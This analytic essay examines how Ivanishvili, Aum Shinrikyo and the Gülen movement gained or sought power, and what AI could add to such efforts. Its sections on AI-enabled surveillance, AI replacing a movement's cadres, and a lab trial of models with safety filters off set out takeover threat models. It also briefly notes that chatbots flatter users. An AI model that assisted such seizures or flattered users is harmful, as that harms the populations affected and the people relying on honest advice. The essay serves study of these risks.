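Bidzina Ivanishvili came to dominate Georgia, a country of fewer than four million people, without AI. He entered politics in 2011 and won an election the next year. In late 2026 his party still governs, and its leaders still answer to him. Elon Musk, whose fortune is more than a hundred times larger, gained no lasting hold on the US Congress from his record donations in the 2026 midterms.

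### A fortune two-fifths the size of the economy

Ivanishvili grew up poor in a Georgian village and made his money in Russia. He sold computers and push-button telephones, then bought banks and metal companies cheaply when the state privatised them. In 2003 he returned to Georgia, where he lived as a recluse and paid for things a government normally provides. According to The New Republic's *Georgia’s Next Leader May Be Bidzina Ivanishvili, a Billionaire Zookeeper*, he bought boots for the army and fuel for police cars, and paid for schools, actors' salaries and the country's main cathedral.

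In October 2011 Ivanishvili announced that he would form a party. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that he wanted to break President Mikheil Saakashvili's "total monopoly on power". The government accused Ivanishvili of "trying to buy Georgia's future".

Forbes put Ivanishvili's fortune at $5.5 billion in 2011, about as much as the Georgian state spent annually, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Georgia Tycoon Ivanishvili Ready to Bid For State Purchase* (2011). Forbes raised its estimate to $6.4 billion in March 2012. Georgia's GDP in 2011 was $15.5 billion, according to World Bank figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Georgia*, so his fortune equalled 36% of GDP on the first estimate and 41% on the second. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *State Purchase with Made-in-Russia Money*, an article hostile to him, put it at more than half of GDP, apparently because it used a lower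 GDP figure.

The Messenger, a Georgian newspaper, put Ivanishvili's wealth at 32% of Georgia's GDP in 2014 and reported that no other billionaire was as rich relative to his country. Russia's 111 billionaires together had wealth equal to 20% of the country's GDP. To match Ivanishvili's 41% of GDP, an American would need more than $12 trillion, over ten times Musk's fortune.

### Winning and leaving office

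The Carnegie Endowment (2011) wrote that Saakashvili's party had "a virtual monopoly over the executive, parliament, local government, and the media". Four days after Ivanishvili's announcement, the authorities stripped him of his citizenship on the grounds that he had also become a French citizen. In April 2012 he founded a party, Georgian Dream. It led a coalition that ranged from pro-Western liberals to nationalists, who agreed on little except their dislike of Saakashvili.

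Courts fined Ivanishvili about $57 million for breaking the rules on party funding, for example by having companies linked to him rent cars to the coalition at low prices. His lawyers had little chance to question the state's witnesses. The fines might have bankrupted an ordinary opposition party, but they were less than 1% of his fortune.

In September 2012 television channels broadcast videos of guards abusing prisoners, and large protests followed. Two weeks later Ivanishvili's coalition won 55% of the vote. If roughly 160,000 of its voters had switched to Saakashvili's party, the two would have tied. Saakashvili accepted the result, and Ivanishvili became prime minister in the first peaceful transfer of power in modern Georgia.

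He resigned after 13 months, named his successor and said he was leaving politics. He returned to serve as party chairman from 2018 to 2021. Since December 2023 he has been honorary chairman, a post the party created for him that carries the right to nominate its candidate for prime minister.

Money alone would not have been enough to bring Ivanishvili to power. Badri Patarkatsishvili, another Georgian billionaire, ran for president in January 2008 and got about 7% of the vote. He owned a major television channel, but the government had taken it off the air and released recordings in which he offered a police official money to help him. Ivanishvili faced a less popular opponent, had a coalition of established parties, and avoided any comparable scandal.

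### How he kept control

Ivanishvili paid for his party when it was in opposition. Once it governed, other rich people had reasons to support it, because the state awards contracts and enforces taxes. JAMnews' *Georgia's richest people* (2026) quotes Tamta Mikeladze, who runs a Georgian campaign group, as saying that 35–40% of the country's 100 richest people have political connections. Roman Gotsiridze, a former governor of the central bank, says that Ivanishvili's own companies win state contracts and enjoy tax advantages.

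His fortune has apparently shrunk relative to the economy. Forbes Georgia's figure for March 2026 is about 7% of GDP, although it may leave out foreign assets. OC Media's *'A list of rich people in a poor country'* reports a Bloomberg estimate of $3.7 billion, which would be nearer 10%. Gotsiridze thinks both figures miss hidden wealth. Even so, his fortune probably fell relative to GDP while his party tightened its hold on Georgia. This suggests that the fortune mattered most in winning power, and that the state itself did more to keep the party there.

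Ivanishvili put former employees in important posts. Irakli Garibashvili, who had worked for his companies and charity, became interior minister at 30 and prime minister at 31. The next prime minister, Giorgi Kvirikashvili, had run Ivanishvili's bank. George Bachiashvili moved from Ivanishvili's holding company in Moscow to a state investment fund. These men were useful to Ivanishvili because they owed their careers to him and had little voter support of their own.

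Employing people did not guarantee Ivanishvili their loyalty, though. Kvirikashvili resigned in 2018 after disagreeing with Ivanishvili, who had just returned as party chairman. Bachiashvili fell out with him over money and was in prison by May 2025. Garibashvili is serving five years for money laundering, and prosecutors charged him with bribery in August 2026, according to Apsny.ge's *Главные итоги большого заседания «Грузинской мечты»*. He denies wrongdoing and publishes letters from prison attacking the current prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze. The party presents the case as proof that it punishes corruption even among its own leaders, but the case is also a warning to anyone else in the party thinking of breaking with its founder.

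The courts matter because they can jail opponents and decide who may run for office. Critics say a small group of senior judges controls other judges' careers, and that the party leaves this group alone in return for favourable rulings. In 2023 the United States barred four of these judges from entry over alleged corruption. According to Apsny.ge's *Саакашвили*, the European Commission's 2026 report describes suspicions that the courts are used for repression.

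Before the 2012 election Ivanishvili's family had its own television channel, and his brother's company gave away satellite dishes in the provinces. He no longer needs to own a channel, because critical channels struggle to find advertisers. Gotsiridze told OC Media that only four of the 100 richest Georgians dare to advertise on them. This can put a channel out of business without any official ordering it to close. Parliament has also passed laws that restrict independent media and campaign groups.

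The security services can watch opponents and break up protests, so their chiefs could also endanger Ivanishvili. For a decade he relied partly on Vakhtang Gomelauri, his former bodyguard, who ran the State Security Service and then the interior ministry. In August 2026 a later head of the service, Mamuka Mdinaradze, suddenly left politics. Apsny.ge reports that observers saw the reshuffles that followed as a purge of Mdinaradze's associates.

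### How far does he rule?

In autumn 2026 Ivanishvili chaired a joint meeting of Georgian Dream's leadership and its members of parliament. The party released video without sound that shows senior officials listening silently while he talks, though Kobakhidze called the meeting a lively discussion.

Asked about Ivanishvili in Dublin in November, Kobakhidze said that Ivanishvili plays a very important role and is officially the party's honorary chairman and founder (Geotimes' *ირაკლი კობახიძე* (2026)). On his account, the party's power comes from voters, 54% of whom chose it in the 2024 election, about five times as many as chose any single opposition party.

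Critics call Ivanishvili the country's informal ruler and reject the election result. *37 arguments*, by the anti-corruption group Transparency International Georgia, describes the election as falsified and accuses the authorities of violently breaking up peaceful protests and arresting innocent people. Saakashvili, who is in prison, says that Ivanishvili has in effect abolished parties and elections, but he is not a neutral judge, since Ivanishvili defeated him. The United States sanctioned Ivanishvili in December 2024 for undermining Georgian democracy in Russia's interest. The sanctions were still in force in October 2026, according to Apsny.ge's *США оставили Бидзину Иванишвили в санкционном списке* (2026).

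Outsiders cannot see what instructions Ivanishvili gives, and officials may sometimes agree with him without being told to. Party founders in healthy democracies also choose prime ministers. It matters more whether voters could still remove the ruling party. *Georgia Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the party held 89 of 150 seats and was asking the top court to ban five rival parties. Kobakhidze says that nearly all democratic constitutions allow bans and that these parties have lost their supporters. But if they had lost their supporters, the ruling party would have little reason to ban them.

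The opposition began a new series of protests that month under the slogan "Georgia without Ivanishvili" (JAMnews' *‘Georgia without Ivanishvili’* (2026)). The ruling party said fewer than 500 people came to the first. One protester said others stay silent out of fear, because people with jobs or small businesses know they could be punished (BNT's *Опозиционен митинг в Тбилиси под надслов „Грузия без Иванишвили“*). Low turnout therefore doesn't show that Georgians are content.

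Ivanishvili has come closer to dominance than any of the donors and investors who tried to influence OpenAI or the US Congress. If the court bans the five parties, Georgians will have very few ordinary ways left to reverse his power.

### Other billionaires in politics

In *Billionaire Politicians* (2023), Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts found that 242 of 2,072 people on the Forbes list, or 11.7%, had held or sought a formal political post. China accounts for 116 of these, most of whom sat in assemblies that approve decisions the Communist Party has already made. Outside China the share is about 7%.

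The billionaires who ran for directly elected posts won 80% of the time. They could afford expensive campaigns, and many owned media companies. But they could also wait for a race they were likely to win, so the figure exaggerates what their money achieved.

About 29% of billionaires in autocracies entered politics, compared with 5% in democracies. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that the rich in democracies can usually get what they want by lobbying and donating. Where institutions are weak, a politician who takes their money can more easily break his promises, so the rich have more reason to take office themselves. A lab's patron would face the same commitment problem. Ivanishvili may have learned about it from experience, since he reportedly helped pay for Saakashvili's reforms before the two fell out.

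Winning the highest office does not bring dominance by itself. The study's billionaire prime ministers include Silvio Berlusconi, whom Italian voters removed in the 2006 election, and Thaksin Shinawatra, whom the Thai army overthrew the same year. Ivanishvili faced no comparable army and no rival of similar wealth. Because the study counts only formal posts, it covers his 13 months as prime minister but not most of the years in which he dominated Georgia.

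Georgia's elections worked well enough in 2012 for Ivanishvili, an opposition leader, to win and take office. But Saakashvili had concentrated so much power in the government that whoever beat him would face few checks. An outsider with the same fortune would have had more trouble dominating a country whose courts and local governments were independent, or one whose ruler refused to leave after losing.

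### What AI would have added

AI would have made little difference to the 2012 campaign. Even at $100 per voter, the estimate for ordinary American campaigning, winning over 160,000 voters would have cost $16 million, a quarter of 1% of Ivanishvili's fortune. Cheap AI persuasion would be more useful to an imitator with tens of millions of dollars instead of billions, though his opponents could afford it too.

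AI would help more after the election. Ivanishvili's party appoints the ministers, so it could put AI systems into ministries, which most outsiders have no authority to do. He has repeatedly had to rely on people who later fell out with him or went to prison. AI could do much of the analysis and supervision that he now has to entrust to aides, and could check officials' work for signs of disloyalty. He would still need people to hold the offices, sign the orders and command the police, but they would need less talent and he could give them less independence.

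Surveillance would also become much cheaper. In 2021 someone leaked thousands of files that appeared to be the security service's notes on the phone calls of priests, journalists and diplomats. Writing such notes takes many staff, any of whom might leak them. If a model instead read 10,000 tokens of messages and call transcripts a day for each of three million adults, it would cost about $8 million a year at the price Mistral charges for its largest model.

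The state would still have to obtain the messages, many of which are encrypted, and investigate what the model found. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 3,000 false leads a day. That would be a serious problem for a service trying to find real plotters, but less of one for a service that mainly wanted to frighten people.

### Would AI-enabled seizures come first in countries like Georgia?

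Some people who write about AI risk expect the first AI-enabled seizures of power to happen in countries that use frontier AI without producing it, and expect the methods that work there to spread later to richer countries. A lab follows the laws and political standards of its own country, which may do little to protect people elsewhere. A model that would refuse to help with a coup in Washington might help with one abroad. The United Fruit Company operated lawfully in the United States while its interests in Guatemala helped bring about the coup of 1954. More recently, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia track opposition leaders.

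Georgia's history supports part of the argument. A moderately rich billionaire can outspend everyone else in a small economy, and a small country has far fewer voters to persuade. An AI lab is also less likely to notice misuse in a language and political system that few of its staff know.

But in Uganda and Zambia the people in question were already in government, so those cases are little evidence about outsiders. The most frightening scenarios, in which AI replaces soldiers who might refuse orders, require armies full of autonomous weapons, and rich countries will probably have those first. And an outsider who used AI to seize a weak enough state might well have succeeded without it, as Ivanishvili did. Small states do seem easier for an outsider to dominate, but it is less clear that AI would be the cause.

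A ruler who relied on purchased AI would also depend on its supplier. An American lab could revoke his access, and the US government could order it to. Existing sanctions bar American companies from most dealings with Ivanishvili personally, though they do not cover the ministries his party runs. If AI on foreign computers did the work of Georgian officials, a company or government abroad could paralyse his administration in a day.

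Downloaded models would make him much less dependent on foreign suppliers. Reading messages and writing propaganda do not require the best model, and a small country needs fewer chips for this than the United States would. He could also turn to a Chinese supplier if an American one refused him. Foreign suppliers could probably deny him the most advanced capabilities, but they would find it much harder to stop him from using AI to watch and intimidate his own population.

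## Aum Shinrikyo and whether AI could replace a movement's cadres

Ivanishvili used his fortune to win an election, which gave him control of a state. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo also had money and ran for parliament, but almost nobody voted for it. Its leaders turned to mass violence to try to bring down the state, and failed despite having thousands of followers, including trained scientists. If they failed because of those followers' weaknesses, a movement that could replace some of its people with AI might do better.

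### A sect with money, members and scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first prophesied that his followers could prevent the end of the world, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they had to hasten it.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of how the sect worked in the second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed former leaders in prison, several of them awaiting execution, and warn that these men had gaps in their memories and that others would not or could not talk. By their figures, Aum grew from about 1,300 members in July 1987 to 4,000 at the end of 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 in Japan. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied the sect, told Shainberg of the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that fewer than 3,000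 of these were full-time devotees living in its communities.

Many recruits came from universities where Asahara had lectured. The leaders most involved in the weapons programmes included a physicist from a steel company's research department, a doctor, a chemist with a master's degree and a graduate student who had worked on viruses. Another had left Japan's space agency after a month to join. Lifton thought Aum appealed to people who disliked the conformity of Japanese schools and companies, and that it gave them an intensity they had not found elsewhere. Some still missed it after learning about the murders.

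Followers who moved into Aum's communities gave it everything they owned. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the sect amassed more than $1 billion in assets. If that is right, most of the money must have come after 1990, because an election campaign that cost about $7 million endangered its finances that year.

Asahara and 24 followers stood for the lower house of parliament in that election. He received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes, and none of the 25 won a seat. Many monks and nuns who had left the communities to campaign went back to their old lives. One leader, Kazuaki Okazaki, ran off with $1.5 million and later asked to keep part of it in return for his silence about murders he had helped commit. Asahara told his followers that a secret international conspiracy had caused the defeat, and he concluded that the public was not worth saving.

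Accounts differ on what the leaders wanted after that. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor in the inner circle, wrote in a memoir that Asahara dreamed of bringing down the government and controlling Japan (Cult Education Institute, *Inside Matsumoto's Head*). Lifton thought Asahara wanted to bring about the end of the world by starting a world war. On 20 March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. According to Lifton, they had planned a far larger attack for that November, and improvised this one when they heard the police were about to raid them.

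### Loyal followers who did poor work

The argument that rulers need people depends on the chance that those people will refuse, but Aum's inner circle almost never did. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, writes that about a dozen insiders carried out the serious crimes, while ordinary members helped without knowing it. The insiders began by hiding an accidental death in 1988. A few months later they killed a follower, Shuji Taguchi, who had seen the accident and wanted to leave. Each crime made it harder for anyone involved to go to the police.

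Asahara always sent several people to commit a crime. One of them later told a court that they watched one another, and that each assumed somebody else would object if the order was wrong. When the doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, became depressed after helping to murder a lawyer and his family, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that this had built his trust in Asahara. He said he felt no such distress about the later violence.

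This obedience made the group much less competent. Asahara promoted those who endured the harshest religious training, so authority and money went to people badly placed to judge technical work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes leaders exaggerating their progress to please him. In one case, tests suggested a weapon was harmless, but the leaders used it anyway. When nobody died, they blamed the product, the equipment and the wind.

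Secrecy did further damage. Few people could know about the weapons, so the insiders could not look for better-qualified help among thousands of educated members. The man in charge of the biological programme had studied viruses and lacked practical experience of the different organisms he was trying to grow. The sect also tended to make things it could have bought more easily from outsiders, partly to avoid attention.

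Danzig and his co-authors take little comfort from these failures. Aum wasted money on absurd projects and had repeated accidents, yet it kept going until one of its weapons worked. In a 1999 book later quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Lifton warned that the next such group might not be "as inept, or as encumbered by its own madness".

### Why the police took so long

The police had plenty of reasons to investigate Aum before 1995. After the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto was murdered, one of the sect's badges was left in his home. Neighbours, parents and former members complained for years. But Aum was legally a religious corporation, which gave it tax breaks and some protection from official interference. Tokyo's government had at first refused to grant this status, but gave in after Aum's members confronted officials, held demonstrations and threatened to sue the governor. Disputes over jurisdiction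 and a reluctance to investigate religious groups also held the police back.

Even this half-hearted policing disrupted the sect. In late 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building weapons facilities on the land. According to Bleek, Asahara's circle took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the facilities. The sect did not seriously resume its biological work until 1992.

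Once the authorities took Aum seriously, it collapsed quickly. Police first raided the sect on 22 March 1995, two days after the subway attack (World Religions and Spirituality Project, *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*). Thousands of officers worked on the case and soon found suspicious purchases by the sect's front companies. By early 2004 courts had tried 189 members and sentenced 11 to death (CESNUR, *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*). Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in 2018. The state has kept Aum's main successor, Aleph, under surveillance since 2000 and requires it to report to a security agency every three months.

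### Why members are a risk to a covert group

Aum's troubles fit a general account of secret organisations in the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013). Leaders of such groups need other people's skill and labour, so they have to delegate. But the members who do the work often disagree with the leaders about how to serve the cause. Some are more violent than the leaders want, and some steal. Leaders can try to control them as an ordinary employer would, by keeping records, demanding reports and punishing disobedience. But the police may find any record or message, and a member who resents being punished may inform on the group.

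Leaders therefore have to choose between control and secrecy. They face the same choice when deciding how much to tell members, who do better work when they know more about the plan but can then also reveal more. Boing Boing (2013) summarises Shapiro's finding that groups from the IRA to al-Qaeda kept detailed accounts of pay and spending, even though such records could help police unravel the whole organisation if they captured a leader. Leaders accepted this risk because members left to themselves launched attacks that damaged the cause.

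Shapiro thinks these burdens normally stop covert groups from working effectively. Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015) reports that he treats al-Qaeda before 11 September 2001 as an exception, because it could operate in Afghanistan with unusual security. Aum had a weaker version of the same advantage. Its legal status and police caution let it own land, run laboratories and discipline members inside a rich democracy.

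Aum differs from Shapiro's picture because its insiders were so devoted that disobedience was a fairly small problem, though Okazaki shows that it existed. The larger problem was that devoted people told Asahara what he wanted to hear. A leader who selects followers for loyalty may control them more easily but be worse informed as a result.

A leader who needs fewer people might find it easier to keep a plan secret. Suppose each insider has a 3% chance of exposing the group in any year, independently of the others. The chance that twelve insiders all keep the secret for five years is 0.97 to the power of 60, or about 16%. With three insiders it is about 63%. The 3% is invented, and in reality one defection often leads to others, but a smaller group would still be more likely to keep the secret. A leak also has to reach someone who will act on it. Several people tried to warn the Japanese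 authorities about Aum, and for years it made little difference.

### What AI could take over

Janja Lalich, a sociologist who studies cults, writes that their leaders want bright, obedient followers who will recruit, raise money, run businesses and keep other members in line. AI could do much of this work.

The clearest gain would be in planning and expert advice. Asahara's insiders could not consult a specialist without revealing the secret to someone who might talk. A model running on their own computers, where no provider could monitor it, would have given them some of that expertise without that risk. It would also have been cheap, since $1 million a year would pay for about three agents for each of Aum's dozen insiders.

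AI advice might also have exposed mistakes, provided that the model was honest and Asahara wanted to know, but neither is certain. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and retraining a model to be perfectly obedient might make this worse. Asahara's followers had test results suggesting that a weapon did not work, and they went ahead anyway. A more capable adviser would have given them better reasons to stop, but it could not have made Asahara care more about the truth than about his prophecies.

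Accounting and supervision are well suited to AI. A model could check spending, notice missing money and read members' messages for signs of doubt, without a human supervisor who might become disloyal. This would reduce the cost of control in Shapiro's sense. But records would still be a danger, because a system that had managed the group's money and messages for years would hold most of the evidence against the group, and the police would need to seize only one copy that they could unlock.

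AI would also make propaganda cheaper, but Aum illustrates how little that may achieve. If AI had spoken to every voter in Asahara's district and won over one in twenty, the generous figure used for American elections, he would have had about 5% of the vote. His party ran only 25 candidates for a 512-seat chamber, so it would have been a small opposition group even if all of them had won.

AI would probably be more useful for recruiting a devoted minority. Asahara first attracted people by teaching them in person, but by 1988 he had too many new followers to initiate himself, so the sect invented substitutes, such as selling them his bathwater to drink. A chatbot imitating his voice could have talked to each of them every night, answered their questions and remembered their troubles. It might not have kept them, though. The former members Lifton interviewed spoke about intense physical practices,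 visions and a community of special people, which a chatbot might not reproduce. Each new recruit would also bring back the risk of leaks that AI was supposed to reduce.

AI would help much less with the sect's physical needs, which included land, buildings and supplies. The land purchase led to arrests, neighbours complained about smells, and the supplies left a trail of receipts. An AI system could draft the documents for a front company, but a seller would still need somewhere to deliver the goods and someone to receive them.

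### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Someone also has to do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much AI helped beginners do it. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, five tasks that together model how biologists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

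Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. So few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain, and it is compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish as internet users. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher completion rates, 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group.

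Other results were more favourable to AI. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each task before getting stuck. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

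The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements. People who used the models more did not do better.

The trial made the work easier than it would be for a real movement by giving participants a laboratory and supplies, which are among the hardest things for a secret group to obtain unnoticed. But participants worked alone for eight weeks, whereas Aum's people worked together for years. The models were also far behind those of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. They mention newer models trained specifically for biology, and tools that automate laboratory work. Automation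 could one day replace much of the hands-on skill, but a movement without its own machines would then depend on a company that could refuse the job.

The researchers suspect that experts get more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. If so, a movement like Aum would gain more from AI than the novices did, but only because it already had scientists. AI would then make a small trained cadre more productive, and the leader would still depend on that cadre just as much.

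### Destroying a state and ruling one

A few people can do enormous damage, and AI may let them do more, but ruling requires far more people to keep obeying instructions. Aum organised itself like a government, with more than a dozen "ministries", including ones for finance, foreign affairs and science, but nobody outside its communities took orders from them.

Asahara's doctrine did not have to explain how an attack would put the sect in power over existing society, because he expected almost everyone outside the sect to die. Lifton says that members saw themselves as the future leaders of whatever remained after the war. A group with more worldly aims would need such an explanation, because chaos usually benefits people who already hold power and can declare an emergency. The subway attack did not bring down the government, and it united police and security agencies that had previously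 failed to cooperate.

A group might instead threaten an attack and demand obedience. It could perhaps get money or the release of prisoners while its members stayed hidden. To govern, however, its leaders would have to identify themselves and keep giving orders, and the state would then know whom to arrest. Their threat would have to remain credible while soldiers searched for the people behind it. Aum never had such a threat, although a group with much more capable AI and weapons conceivably could.

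A movement that replaced nearly all its members with AI might somehow remove a government, but the obvious objection is that it would then have no one to govern through, because AI could do officials' work but would not have their authority. In Aum's case, police officers and tax collectors would also have had good reason to resist new rulers who had just attacked them.

The best reply is that whoever takes a state's top posts can inherit its officials. Ivanishvili, for example, did not have to bring his own civil service. Officials may also obey a usurper because they need their salaries or expect him to win. He could recruit supporters after his victory instead of before, and AI could then help a small group of rulers supervise a large and reluctant staff.

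But Ivanishvili's officials obeyed him at first because he had won an election. A movement that took power through an attack would have to persuade officials that resistance was hopeless, probably within days, which would be hard for a dozen people using AI. Loyal followers already inside the ministries and the army would make it much easier, so a movement that wants to rule might prefer to place its cadres in state offices, as the Gülen movement did in Turkey.

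## The Gülen movement and the placing of followers inside a state

Followers of the Turkish preacher Fethullah Gülen became teachers, police officers, judges and soldiers, whereas Aum's most devoted members withdrew from society. For about a decade, Gülen's followers helped Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party take over the Turkish state from its secular establishment. Erdoğan then drove them out of public office and ended up with far more power than he had when the alliance began.

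### Schools, donors and an unknown number of followers

Gülen began preaching in İzmir in the 1960s, when Turkey's officially secular state often kept openly religious people out of good posts. He argued that the country had enough mosques and needed schools, so that children from pious families could become doctors and judges. His movement calls itself Hizmet, Turkish for "service". In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), two representatives of the movement, Özcan Keleş and Yüksel Alp Aslandoğan, told British MPs that it had founded about 2,000 schools, half of them in Turkey. Gülen moved to Pennsylvania in 1999 and lived there until he died in 2024.

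The movement also ran student dormitories, courses for university entrance exams, hospitals, television channels and the newspaper Zaman. Supporters pledged money at annual meetings. Some shared the cost of one student's scholarship, while a rich businessman might build a whole school. Aslandoğan accepted that the total was probably hundreds of millions of dollars. The biggest donors included Turkey's largest furniture manufacturer.

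Nobody knows how many followers there were. The British government's *Country policy and information note* (2025) quotes the scholar Caroline Tee's very rough estimate of 500,000 to 2 million close affiliates in Turkey before 2016. Tee describes a core of dedicated disciples, a wider circle of sympathisers and donors, and a much larger group of customers, some of whom didn't know their child's school or their bank had anything to do with Gülen. Turkish prosecutors describe a seven-layer hierarchy headed by 17 people chosen by Gülen, but Keleş said the movement had no membership list and no single chain of command.

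### Presence or infiltration?

The Turkish parliament's foreign affairs committee told the British MPs that the movement had used its schools to recruit children, given them stolen answers to entrance exams, and placed them in the police, courts, army and intelligence service. According to the indictment quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), followers in public institutions formed cells of up to five people under a superior known as a "brother". Members of one cell did not know about the others, so exposing one cell left the rest intact. If this is accurate, the movement had a better defence against informers than Aum's inner circle, whose members knew about one another's crimes.

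The most quoted evidence of intent is a recording from the late 1990s in which Gülen told followers to move through "the veins of the system" unnoticed until they reached every centre of power. In the same period he advised them to look like "men of law" in order to rise, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Blattman's *The master class on stealthily taking over a state*. Aslandoğan replied that broadcasters had spliced together separate remarks, and that Gülen had been trying to calm judges who wanted to rebel against a hostile minister. Prosecutors used the recording in a case against Gülen, and Turkey's highest criminal court upheld his acquittal in 2008.

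Keleş compared the movement's graduates to those of Oxford and Cambridge, who held 57% of the top posts in the British civil service. He argued that good schools produce many officials, and that religious officials hid their views because the state discriminated against them. This could explain why so many followers held office and why they were secretive about being followers. But it doesn't explain officials acting together for the movement's benefit. The strongest evidence that they did comes from the trials of army officers.

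### The alliance with Erdoğan

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the 2002 election, but the army and the courts were full of secular officials who distrusted it. The army had forced out several earlier governments. Gülen's movement had no party of its own, but it had educated people who could fill state posts. In 2007 the army publicly warned against the AKP's candidate for president, and in 2008 prosecutors tried to have the party banned.

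Over the next few years police and prosecutors put hundreds of officers and other secular figures on trial for allegedly plotting coups. Al (2018) writes in *Long Read Review* that most of the accusations rested on evidence that pro-Gülen police and prosecutors had fabricated. The Middle East Institute's *Unpacking Turkey's Failed Coup* reports that Erdoğan later called the trials fabrications and that courts cleared the defendants. Aslandoğan told the MPs that the movement had supported the trials because no officer had ever answered to a civilian court for earlier coups. He admitted that there had been no outcry within the movement when the trials violated defendants' rights.

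The political scientist Hakan Yavuz argues that Gülen's followers fully controlled the police by 2007 and the judiciary by 2010. "Fully" may be too strong, but people who opposed them had reason to be afraid. Hanefi Avcı, a police chief once close to the movement, published a book in 2010 accusing it of infiltrating the police and manipulating the trials. The authorities arrested him soon afterwards on charges of helping a left-wing militant group.

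Once the army was weaker, the allies needed each other less. They disagreed over Israel and over talks with Kurdish militants. In 2012 prosecutors tried to question the head of the intelligence service, who was close to Erdoğan. Erdoğan moved to close the exam-preparation schools where the movement recruited. In December 2013 officials linked to Gülen raided the homes of dozens of people in a corruption investigation that reached Erdoğan's circle. He called the investigation an attempted coup and dismissed thousands of police and judicial officials.

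Keleş said that the investigation had begun two years earlier and that the corruption was real. The corruption could have been real even if the prosecutors had a political motive, but the government shut down the cases before a court could judge them.

### The coup attempt of July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus with tanks, bombed parliament, took the chief of the general staff hostage and attacked the hotel where Erdoğan was staying. According to official figures, 8,651 soldiers took part, about 1.5% of the armed forces. Most of the army stayed loyal, and crowds answered Erdoğan's call to resist in the streets. The coup failed within hours, after more than 250 people had died.

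The Turkish government holds Gülen responsible. *Türkiye launches nationwide FETÖ sweep, seeks 968 suspects* (2026), in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, says that he gave the signal through a coded message in a broadcast that March, and that his officers acted because they expected the army to dismiss them soon. Gülen condemned the coup the same night. He denied any part in it, called for an international inquiry, and promised to return to Turkey at his own expense if it found against him.

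In *Turkey's July 15th Coup*, edited by Balci and Yavuz (2018), the academic contributors agree that Gülenist circles in the army organised the coup, and mostly reject the theory that Erdoğan staged it. Gotev's *UK Clears Gulenists Of Turkey's 'Coup' Accusations* reports, however, that the head of German foreign intelligence saw no evidence of the movement's involvement, and that the EU's intelligence centre blamed a range of Erdoğan's opponents. Gotev's headline exaggerates a British committee's findings. According to Wired-Gov's *Repression or recovery?* (2017), the committee concluded that individual Gülenists had taken part but that the evidence against the movement as a whole, or its leader, was inconclusive.

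The safest reading of the public evidence is probably still that Gülen's followers held many posts in the Turkish state and some used them against the movement's enemies. Some of the plotters of the 2016 coup attempt were very likely Gülenists, but it is much less certain that Gülen ordered it.

### Mass dismissals and a stronger president

Keleş said that the government removed 2,750 members of the judiciary within six hours of the coup, which suggests that somebody had drawn up lists in advance. Over the next two years the government dismissed more than 130,000 public employees by emergency decree. The first decree also closed over 1,000 private schools and 15 universities.

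Tens of thousands of followers were thought to work in the bureaucracy, but nobody knew who they were, according to ECFR's *The good, the bad and the Gülenists*. The authorities therefore relied on indirect signs, such as an account at Bank Asya, a child at one of the movement's schools, a newspaper subscription, reports from neighbours, or use of the messaging app ByLock. By July 2026 courts had convicted 127,102 people over alleged links to the movement, about 26 times the 4,891 convicted of taking part in the coup, according to official figures relayed in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *More than 5,000 accused of Gülen links caught trying to cross* (2026). In May 2026 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rights of Şaban Yasak, whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation without showing that he knew the movement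 had become one.

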